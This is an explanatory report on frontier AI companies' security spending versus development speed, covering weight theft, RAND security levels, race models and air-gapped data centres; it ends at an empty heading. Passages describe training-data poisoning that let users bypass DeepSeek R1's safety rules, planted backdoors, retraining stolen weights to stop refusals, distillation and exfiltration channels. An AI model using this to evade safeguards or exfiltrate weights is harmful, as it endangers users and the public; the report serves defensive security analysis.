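# Security investment versus speed in AI companies under competition

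## What does an AI company have to protect, and from whom?

Frontier AI companies, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, train AI models at or near the most capable in the world. These models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so criminals and foreign governments have a reason to steal them. Each company has to decide how much money, staff and time to devote to protecting what it has already made instead of building its next model, knowing that a delay of a few months can lose it the lead. That decision depends first on what could be stolen and who might try to steal it.

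### Weights and ideas

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model gives good answers, and the final numbers are called the model weights. Nearly all the company's spending goes into producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American non-profit research organisation RAND on which most later work in this field builds, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary on models that companies keep to themselves, put the cost of the largest training runs near $1 billion.

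A thief who copies the file skips all of that. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the model. In 2024, the computing power was estimated to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is the layout that the weights fit into, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

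Anyone who copies a model's weights can escape the company's safeguards. The company runs its question filters, logs and account bans on its own servers, so they don't apply to a copy run elsewhere. The company also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but whoever holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. *Security*, a talk by Thiergart (2025) on protecting data centres and weights, ranked this danger well above the loss of expensive property. The company also can't recall the weights once they leak. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently.

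A company defending a frontier model against exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a network, has one real advantage in the size of the weights, which run to terabytes. If the company limits outgoing data from the machines that hold a two-terabyte model to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days of uninterrupted copying, and the company ought to notice in that time. Experts consulted by RAND disagreed about whether such limits work in practice. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to ordinary work, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive. Staff also seldom need the weights themselves, so the company can give them the model's output through an interface that makes copying the weights very hard.

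None of this helps much with algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better. Some are big engineering systems, but others fit into a few lines of code. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, gives the example of the transformer's attention mechanism, the idea behind nearly all of today's language models. It could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Insights are found in code, documents, message channels and people's heads, and a researcher who changes jobs takes many of them along. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to what their work needs.

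Whether the theft of model weights or of a training recipe would hurt more depends on the thief. A criminal gang with rented hardware can use stolen weights at once but can do little with a recipe except sell it. A state-backed laboratory with its own data centres might well prefer the recipe, since it can apply it to every model it trains from then on. The gains from better methods are large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that they halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

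### Sabotage, customer data and distillation

Theft is a failure of confidentiality. The other two classic aims of information security are integrity, meaning that nobody has secretly altered the data, and availability, meaning that systems work when people need them. Sabotage of training is chiefly an attack on integrity, because the attacker changes the model instead of taking it.

*AI Integrity*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates attacks that make a model worse at its job from attacks that plant a hidden behaviour in it, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. A saboteur may not have to break in. IAPS reports that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past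 the model's safety rules.

Thiergart expects sabotage to remain a threat even if theft is no longer worthwhile. A country whose own models have caught up has less to gain from stealing a rival's weights and more to gain from slowing the rival down, especially once AI systems do much of the research and a few lost weeks might be impossible to make up. Thiergart concedes that nobody knows how long such a setback would last, but the incentive seems real.

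Customer data, a more familiar worry, includes the conversations, documents, source code and account details that users provide. Losing it harms the customers first and doesn't give the thief a model. A company can protect one kind of asset well and another poorly, and the incidents that AI Frontiers lists were of different kinds. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models, which is a loss of insights. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases. That July a staff member of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI, which would let a stranger use the models but not necessarily copy them.

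A company can also copy the abilities of a rival's model without a break-in, through distillation. It asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, warned about this in September 2026 together with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because it only requires the answers, which the company sells. It is less clear how much the companies that copy gain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities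 of distilled models may not hold up over time.

### Why unreleased models are the best prize

Outsiders can distill only the models they can use. But every major model spends months inside the company before release while staff test and refine it, and some may never be released. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it did not plan to release for months.

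AI Frontiers argues that stealing a model after its release leaves a rival several months behind, so a rival that wants to catch up has to steal a model as soon as it is trained. Internal models are also the first to acquire dangerous skills, such as hacking or designing biological weapons. They are the first that can do part of the work of building their successors, so a thief could use them for its own research. Saboteurs have a further reason to target these models, because staff constantly modify them and a flaw planted in a model that helps train the next one could spread to later models.

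An unreleased model is in one respect easier to protect than a model sold over the internet. Customers must be able to reach the machines running a commercial model at any hour, which RAND identifies as a serious constraint on how far a company can isolate it. An internal model has no such customers, so isolating it would not reduce sales. It would make the model slower and less convenient for researchers to use, though, and that may matter more to the company than lost sales would.

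### Attackers and the five levels

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 distinct methods that could help someone steal weights. RAND included a method if there was evidence of its use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several reported cases that had never become public. The methods range from guessing passwords to military takeover, and include bribery, blackmail, planted job applicants and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

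Some attacks depend on a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so even a company that installs every update is vulnerable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million per zero-day, and cite a finding that these flaws stay out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after an attacker's developer first detects them.

The experts broadly agreed that insider risk is serious. This is the danger that people with legitimate access will steal, commit sabotage or be made to help an attacker. In 2024, according to Axios, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

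RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they put into a single operation, and defined a security level to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | It stops amateurs, including hackers who attack at random. | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
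| SL2 | It stops most professional hackers who are looking for an easy opportunity. | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | It stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees. | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one insider with far less money but real access |
| SL4 | It stops most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help |
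| SL5 | It stops most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with a state's help |

RAND words its security levels cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely" hold off the attackers its level covers, while for SL5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim this. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

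From SL3 to SL4, the kind of help available to attackers changes, while the difference in money looks small. A state can give its hackers legal cover, intercept communications and lend them tools built up over years. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably ones that the three weaker classes of attacker cannot use but one or both of the stronger classes can, so a company that has only worried about criminals may not have thought of them.

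In this framework, strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. Excellent software defences do little good if an attacker can bribe an employee, so a company that wants to reach a level has to pay for nearly all of that level's protections. The framework also classes attackers by headcount and budget as they stood in 2024. In May 2025 Thiergart pointed to someone who had already used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in Linux. If AI does more of the attackers' work, a gang of ten can do what used to take many more people, and a given level of protection will stop fewer attackers than the table suggests.

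### What the experts could not agree on

RAND's experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed on details of SL3, but they disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

If SL3 is enough, a company that goes beyond it wastes a good deal of money. If nothing can stop a top-priority operation, SL5 is also a waste, though SL4 might still be worth having against the routine operations that the leading states can each run more than a hundred times a year. The case for SL5 depends on strong states being able to get past ordinary corporate security, and on much better security usually keeping them out.

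SL3 may not be enough. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who relies on published breaches will underestimate the best attackers. Outsiders cannot check this, and experts' answers seem to depend on their professional background. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put similar questions about insights to 20 experts, those from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of measures such as soundproofed and electromagnetically shielded rooms, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential.

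Security helps even against a great power, which can mount only a handful of billion-dollar operations. If only such an operation can breach a company, the attacker has to choose between that company and other targets. But RAND also warns that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so one more attack costs them far less than the full price.

Experts disagreed most heatedly about security measures that interfere with work. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They overwhelmingly agreed on one technical measure, confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while it is being processed, even from the machine's operator. In mid-2024, RAND considered it a major improvement within reach, though not yet ready for production.

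Brass-Gershovich and colleagues noticed that experts in the dispute over insights differed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption of strong security. Experts on both sides generally did not deny that strong security was needed or that it was disruptive.

### The choice

At one extreme, a company can use an air gap, which separates a computer network from every outside network, including the internet. In principle, data then gets in or out only when somebody carries it, but RAND's 38 attack methods include ways into air-gapped networks. SL5 calls for this kind of isolation for all weights outside production use. At the other extreme is cloud hosting, which means running training or services on computers that another company owns and operates. It lets a company start quickly and expand when it needs to, and it is not reckless in itself, since the large providers'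 platforms include various protections. Companies that use it usually add lighter measures, such as staff training and vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history and loyalties before and during employment.

Security reviews placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of a five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (December 2026). Reaching the top level, SL5, is too expensive for any single company, according to AI Frontiers. Stronger security also takes engineers away from improving the next model and slows the researchers who remain on that work. Some measures take years to prepare, so a company cannot wait for proof of danger before starting on them. A company that puts them off gets its next model sooner but builds up security debt, which consists of known weaknesses and postponed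 protections.

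## Why might a company with ample money still underinvest in security?

A company that can pay for a billion-dollar training run can also afford guards, locked-down computers and a large security team, but it may still buy less protection than the rest of the world would want. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, gives two reasons. The company suffers only a fraction of the harm when someone breaks into its systems, and if it invests heavily on its own, it loses ground to rivals that don't.

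A company might underinvest in security because some of the harm would fall on others, or because the delay could lose it the market to rivals. Either reason would be enough alone. A monopolist could still ignore harm to strangers, and a company that bore all the harm itself might still spend too little on security if a month's delay meant losing the market.

### Who pays for a theft?

A company may underinvest in security because some of the harm from a breach is what economists call an externality, meaning it falls on people outside the decision. In Nevo's example, a foreign government plants a backdoor (a hidden way in) and saves it for a war. The company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to look for the backdoor. Stolen weights can also harm people who had no dealings with the company, as when a thief removes a model's safeguards and uses it to attack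 hospitals or banks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such a thief faces none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that give the company a reason to be careful.

A break-in may not embarrass the company, because the public may never learn of it, as Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025). The break-in could then harm users and national security without directly harming the company.

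Companies already have strong incentives to guard their own secrets, as Nevo grants, and for some thefts those incentives seem sufficient. If a commercial rival steals a training recipe and uses it to win customers, the company bears most of the loss. It may even lose more than society does, since the rival's customers get a better product. A company can also overspend on security. If a spy agency will rob whichever company is easiest to rob, each company gains by being slightly harder to rob than the others, and part of that spending only shifts the theft to another company.

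The reply is weaker when the thief is a criminal gang or an intelligence agency that wants a model's weights for its own use. Such a thief doesn't open a competing chatbot service and may not learn how to build the next model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal the architecture but few other research insights, unless the company trained the model on its own internal documents. After such a theft, the company keeps most of its customers and much of its technical lead, while the thief gets a powerful model without safeguards. But Banerjee adds that anyone able to take the weights has probably taken many of the algorithmic secrets too.

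Nobody has a good estimate of how the harm from stolen model weights divides between the company and everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, although RAND had earlier counted one or two leaks. Companies therefore have almost no record of past losses to plan with. Still, it is hard to think of a serious misuse of stolen weights that would harm only the company.

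### What would a rational company spend?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, offer a much-cited way to work out the right amount. Let z be what a company spends on security, L the money it loses if an attacker gets in, and S(z) the chance of that happening after it has spent z. The company should choose z to make this sum as small as possible:

S(z)L + z

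The total cost of security risk to a company is its expected loss from a breach plus what it spends on security. Each extra dollar of security spending lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, so the company should stop when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. The company's wealth isn't part of this calculation, so a rich company and a poor one that would lose the same amount in a breach should spend the same amount on security, provided the poor one can find the money.

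Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that the right amount never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the loss the company would expect with no extra security. They proved it for two broad families of S and left open whether it holds for every S with diminishing returns. The result also needs several conditions:

- Security has no fixed costs, so even a small sum buys some protection.
- The company is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $1 million.
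- Attackers don't respond to the company's defences.
- The possible loss is not catastrophic. Gordon and Loeb write that they did not intend the model for national assets.

Frontier AI companies break most of these conditions. Some protections, such as an air-gapped building, can't be bought in small increments. Intelligence agencies respond to defences, and the optimal spending can be substantially higher in models that include such an attacker. Gordon and Loeb also set aside losses of the kind a theft would cause if it ended in mass casualties. So 37% is not a ceiling on what society should want a company to spend on protecting its weights, but their model still shows how the right amount changes with L and with the price of security.

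In an invented example, a company has a 20% chance of losing its weights if it spends nothing extra on security. Extra spending of z lowers that chance to S(z) = 0.2/(0.01z + 1), with z and L in millions of dollars. The first $100 million cuts the risk to 10%, but reaching 5% takes $300 million in total. The sum above is smallest when (0.01z + 1)² = 0.002L.

| Illustrative case | Loss that counts (L) | Best spending (z) | Remaining risk |
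|---|---|---|---|
| The company counts only its own loss. | 10,000 | 347 | 4.5% |
| The company counts everyone's loss. | 100,000 | 1,314 | 1.4% |
| The company counts only its own loss, and each dollar of security also costs three dollars in delay. | 10,000 | 124 | 8.9% |
| The delay costs the same, but somebody else pays the security bill. | 10,000 | 158 | 7.7% |

Left to itself, the company spends $347 million on security, about 17% of the $2 billion it would otherwise expect to lose. Raising that to $1,314 million would cost it another $967 million and reduce its own expected loss by only $306 million, so it serves its own interests by stopping at $347 million. Everyone else would gain about $2.75 billion from the extra spending, but they aren't paying for it.

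Large, all-or-nothing projects widen the gap. After spending $347 million, the company still expects to lose $447 million, so it would refuse any secure building that costs more than that, even one that removed all the remaining risk. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is about $4.5 billion. That would justify a $1 billion building, but not the tens of billions that Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to need, unless several companies shared them or a theft did far more harm than the example assumes.

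### When time costs more than money

In the third row of the table, each dollar spent on security also causes three dollars in losses from delay. The company spends only $124 million and keeps nearly twice the risk. If a government or a donor paid the entire security bill, the company would raise its purchases only to $158 million, because it would still bear the losses from delay. If the delay were removed and the company paid the bill itself, its purchases would go back to $347 million. Delay may therefore limit a rich company's security investment more than the price of security does.

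Brundage thinks security's main drawback for companies is that it slows their work, more than the spending on staff and equipment. Restricting access to model weights means fewer employees can contribute to some projects, and compartmentalisation means fewer people look at each research problem. When Brundage wrote, no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival in the main competition over large language models. A company would therefore find it untenable to adopt a measure that halved its speed or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor.

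But Brundage also says that most measures have a much smaller effect, and the three-to-one ratio in the example is invented. If each dollar spent on security caused only ten cents' worth of delay, the company would spend $326 million, almost as much as if security caused no delay. So the argument depends on how much particular measures slow research, and there is little evidence about that.

Some low spending may also be sensible. In Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions relating security spending to the chance of a breach, very leaky information is so expensive to protect that a firm does best to spend nothing on it. In one of their numerical cases, with a possible loss of $400,000, security is worth buying only if the chance of a breach without it is between about 10% and 70%. Their example of information above that range is a firm's plan to sell one of its divisions, which too many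 people could leak for it to be worth guarding. Many algorithmic insights can leak just as easily. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much, and would rather concentrate on protecting model weights. A company that guards its weights closely but lets some ideas leak may therefore have the right priorities.

### How a race changes the price of delay

A delay costs a company so much because its rivals keep moving. If they all slowed by a month, none would lose its place to another. Part of the three dollars in the example therefore passes from the delayed company to its competitors and isn't a loss to society as a whole. Researchers use models of AI races to try to work out what companies do when each faces that private cost.

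*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is the best known model of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here e is the level of enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

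If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Here μ is the importance of capability relative to cutting safety, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero, because cutting safety to win is no longer worth the danger. If all the teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, so it takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. For two teams with μ and e at 1, this raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

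In the November 2026 paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M economist Gan models a longer race, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each devote a fixed share of their computing power to making models more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. Finishing a year ahead of two tied rivals raises a company's chance of winning a commercial prize from 33% to 55%. A catastrophe at any one company destroys what all three stood to gain.

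When these companies race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan takes both assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose the assumed speed. Gan's finding is how the outcome changes under a common rule that sets one research share for all three companies to maximise their joint payoff. Under that rule, they finish in 69 months and the probability of catastrophe is 6%.

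The difference comes from how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25% in accumulated hazard is enough to pay for the wait. A racing company requires:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies (Gan's value is 3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the advantage of arriving early (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). With these values the requirement is 8.3%, which is 33 times the 0.25% that impatience alone accounts for. Another 0.5 points arise because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

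The contest between companies and their disregard for harm to others are close to Nevo's two factors, and in Gan's model they multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives any gain from speed three times as much weight relative to that hazard. Removing the contest alone lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, and making each company count all of its own hazard lowers it to 33%. But if racing is assumed to carry a 25% risk instead of 75%, ignoring the harm to others explains slightly more of the gap, on average, than the contest does. If the race lasts less than about 13 months, the assumed speed isn't a stable choice, however strong the contest.

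Gan also calculates the effect of one company slowing down alone. If it slows to the common-rule pace, its two rivals slow down a little too, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up to take advantage. The risk falls to 57%, but that reduction is only about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve.

Both models concern safety in general, meaning the danger that an AI system itself does something disastrous, and neither includes theft. In these models, a disaster ruins the careless company along with everyone else. A theft may leave the careless company almost unharmed, which gives it less reason to take precautions than the models suggest. But a theft by a competitor can also make the company lose the prize it is racing for, which gives it more reason. The models' reasoning that competition makes delay more damaging to a company should also apply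 to security, but their percentages don't.

More money doesn't necessarily make a company more careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), more resources per company always bring forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. If the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

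Competition can also make companies wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that some companies deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, while others hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. Such waiting doesn't help security if companies are waiting for better protection. A company that pays to develop it may also make it cheaper for its competitors, so each has a reason to let another go first.

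### Would companies invest if they were sure that others did?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cheated. It could also be an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. Suppose each of two companies can either secure its models or rush. The invented payoffs below are for one company, and higher is better.

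| The company's choice | Dilemma: rival secures | Dilemma: rival rushes | Assurance: rival secures | Assurance: rival rushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, the company rushes even if it knows that its rival won't, so a promise not to rush won't hold unless someone enforces it. In an assurance game, the company rushes only if it expects its rival to rush, so good evidence that the rival is holding back may be enough to keep it from rushing.

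*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma for competing economies. Each one's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's, so whoever pauses for safety loses ground, and both cut safety to the minimum they can tolerate. But the payoff has no term for a disaster, and the dilemma mostly follows from assuming that players care only about being ahead.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies without assuming in advance which game they are playing. Each can change its speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets above the threshold, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only racing is stable when that risk is low, and only pacing, which means keeping development in step with safety, is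 stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In this model, the companies can restrain themselves without government intervention, and losses to outsiders are left out.

This too is a model of a shared disaster, not of theft. Applied to security, it suggests that a company's incentives vary from measure to measure. A company gains by requiring secure logins whatever its rivals do. Moving all its research onto an isolated network might slow its work so much that it would rather not, even if every rival did. The assurance game applies to measures between these extremes, which are worthwhile for a company only if its competitors adopt them too. Some companies have promised to protect a model if others do likewise, and such a promise makes sense for these measures.

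Companies can't easily tell what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that speeds up secretly can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Security is probably harder to observe than capability, since outsiders can at least try out a released AI model. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that visible capabilities make the race more dangerous. But teams in their model choose once and can't react afterwards, whereas companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival they catch speeding up.

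There is some laboratory evidence that people cooperate conditionally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. If companies behave similarly, the leader may be willing to invest in security while the company in second place is not. But playing a simplified game is quite different from making decisions on a board of directors, and the experiment can't show which game the companies are in.

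### Could better security speed up the race?

More security might speed up the race as well as slow it. If a rival can steal a model soon after its maker finishes training it, winning the race brings only a short lead, and losing isn't so bad. Preventing theft lets the winner keep its lead and makes losing worse, so both companies have more reason to hurry.

Gan's model includes an extreme case of this, in which every company publishes all its findings immediately. None can then get ahead, and each bears all the hazard its research adds to the common effort, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. Theft, however, spreads findings late and only in part. It benefits only the thief, and a thief who takes only weights may learn little about how to build the next model. Gan warns that even voluntary publication restores some of the competition if it is delayed or if companies keep some research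 private.

The opposite argument is that theft takes away time the leader could spend on safety. A company that is a year ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous model and still be first, but not if a rival already has a copy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a scenario in which the weights of a model called Agent-2 leak to a foreign power. Developers then rush to copy and scale up the model without stopping to invent new safeguards, and the safety margin disappears. The formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives a similar result when teams can see each other's capabilities. At the highest enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, but only 0.1 if theft cuts its lead to 0.1.

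*Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple picture in which AI is safe only while its capabilities stay within what the developer can safely handle. A developer near that limit has to hold back, and competition makes this harder. A race also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

Both arguments could be right, because they apply at different times. The risk of theft may discourage a company from starting a sprint, while an actual theft may prompt one. The discouraging effect looks small for commercial companies. They are racing now with security that reviewers put at or just below SL3, so the risk of a state stealing their weights has evidently not stopped them. A model can earn back much of its cost while it is new, and a foreign agency that secretly runs a copy takes few of the company's customers. The effect could be larger for governments, which care more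 about a lasting advantage over each other.

Using security to protect a company's lead helps only if the company uses that lead to be careful. If rivals are a few months behind and can catch up without stealing anything, the leader may not dare to slow down, however well it guards its model weights. Strong security would then keep theft from intensifying the race but would not slow it. Security does more good if the leading companies have also agreed to hold back, because an outsider could otherwise steal a model and overtake them while they wait.

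## How does an air-gapped facility differ from cloud hosting?

Frontier AI companies have for years used cloud hosting, where they reach another company's computers over a network. An air-gapped facility has no outside network connection, so people have to carry all the data in. Air-gapped facilities large enough to train a frontier model are still mainly proposals.

The most detailed plan for it is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The Task Force is a non-profit group that Thiergart helps to lead, and about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre operators take part in its technical work. Version 0.1 of the standard contains 43 requirements, which a company would add to those in the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Most concern buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to arrange. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues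 (2026), in *About*, say the goal is to give companies the option of switching to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the group is still prototyping mock data centres with frontier companies.

### Whose computers does the company use?

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before its public share offering. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic rents from three main cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029. SpaceX owns xAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Anthropic therefore keeps its most valuable property on the premises of companies that compete with it.

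Google has its own data centres, and Axios reported in June 2026 that the company planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI facilities. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft's cloud.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on cloud providers. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land, power and buildings and then manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing power. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar venture in which the investors Macquarie and GIC will own and operate data centres for Anthropic alone. Anthropic builds very little itself. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026,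 and by the end of June had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started.

An AI company that is the only tenant of a data centre doesn't share it with other customers, and may no longer rely on machines owned by a rival, but the landlord's staff still run the building. Macquarie and GIC have promised to fit each site to Anthropic's compute needs, but a site could meet those needs without meeting SL5.

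Speed is the main attraction of the cloud. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes Anthropic's scramble for capacity after demand for Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company. A company that had to wait for an air-gapped facility would have turned those customers away. The large cloud providers also have experienced security teams, which a young AI company would struggle to match, and they sell models to their own customers through services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

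Each cloud provider adds administrators, suppliers and places where the model weights may be stored. Anthropic has spent years on software that distributes its work among four families of chips at different providers. This lowers its costs and keeps any one supplier from dictating terms, but it also means the company has to worry about the security of several kinds of hardware and several providers.

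### Bringing in the training data

Data flows into an ordinary data centre all the time. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a storage zone that often fetches data from outside systems and may send models to other parties. The people who supply the data don't need access to the weights, and neither does a saboteur, who can publish malicious text and wait for the company to collect it, as happened with text that DeepSeek took from public code repositories. A thief can reach the weights over the network, but needs a stolen login or a software flaw to do so.

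All data entering the air-gapped network first goes to an isolated staging area, where it stays until software has scanned it and people have reviewed it, according to the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview*. An attacker can no longer connect to the training machines from abroad but can still try to get something harmful carried in. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian uranium plant, probably arrived on a USB stick.

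An air gap protects a model much better against theft than against poisoned data. The Task Force concedes that the best available methods for detecting malicious training data are insufficient against a sophisticated attacker, and the standard requires companies to invest in research on better ones. Human review doesn't solve the problem either, because people can read only a tiny sample of a frontier model's training data.

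### Storing the weights and moving them between sites

In the cloud, a company typically encrypts its weights and keeps them in the provider's storage. The simplest place for the key is the provider's key management service, which decrypts data for anyone the company's access policy allows. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, shows how this can fail even if the encryption itself is perfect. An attacker who takes over the company's administrator account finds the encrypted weights and their key, edits the policy to grant access, and decrypts the weights.

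The cloud provider's operators may be able to do something similar, because they control the systems that copy, shut down and reconfigure rented machines. A provider can restrict its operators, and Amazon designed its Nitro System to keep them out entirely and had a third party check the design. Without such a check, outsiders find it hard to verify these restrictions.

Every backup or spare copy of the weights adds risk, because all copies need the same protection and a thief only has to find the least protected one. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops, though this practice was probably on its way out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists three ways an attacker who is already inside could get the weights out: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, and covert channels.

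The SL5 Standard puts the weights in Weight Enclaves, which are small, isolated networks inside the larger air-gapped one. They contain only the machines that need the weights and as little software as possible. The larger network can extend over several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Each link between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

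The SL5 Task Force's *Isolation of System Components* confines each enclave to one building and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. To move a whole model between enclaves, a company has to encrypt it, put it on physical storage and send it under guard. A thief who stole the drive would also need the key. Stealing from inside would probably take at least two accomplices, since two people must approve critical operations on the weights.

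This rule seriously complicates training, because companies increasingly want to train one model in several data centres at once, and the machines must then keep exchanging updates that can be as large as the model itself. The Task Force suggests that some kinds of training could work with one exchange a day, carried by courier, but calls the idea speculative. Training across several sites may not be feasible under the standard.

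### The building and its suppliers

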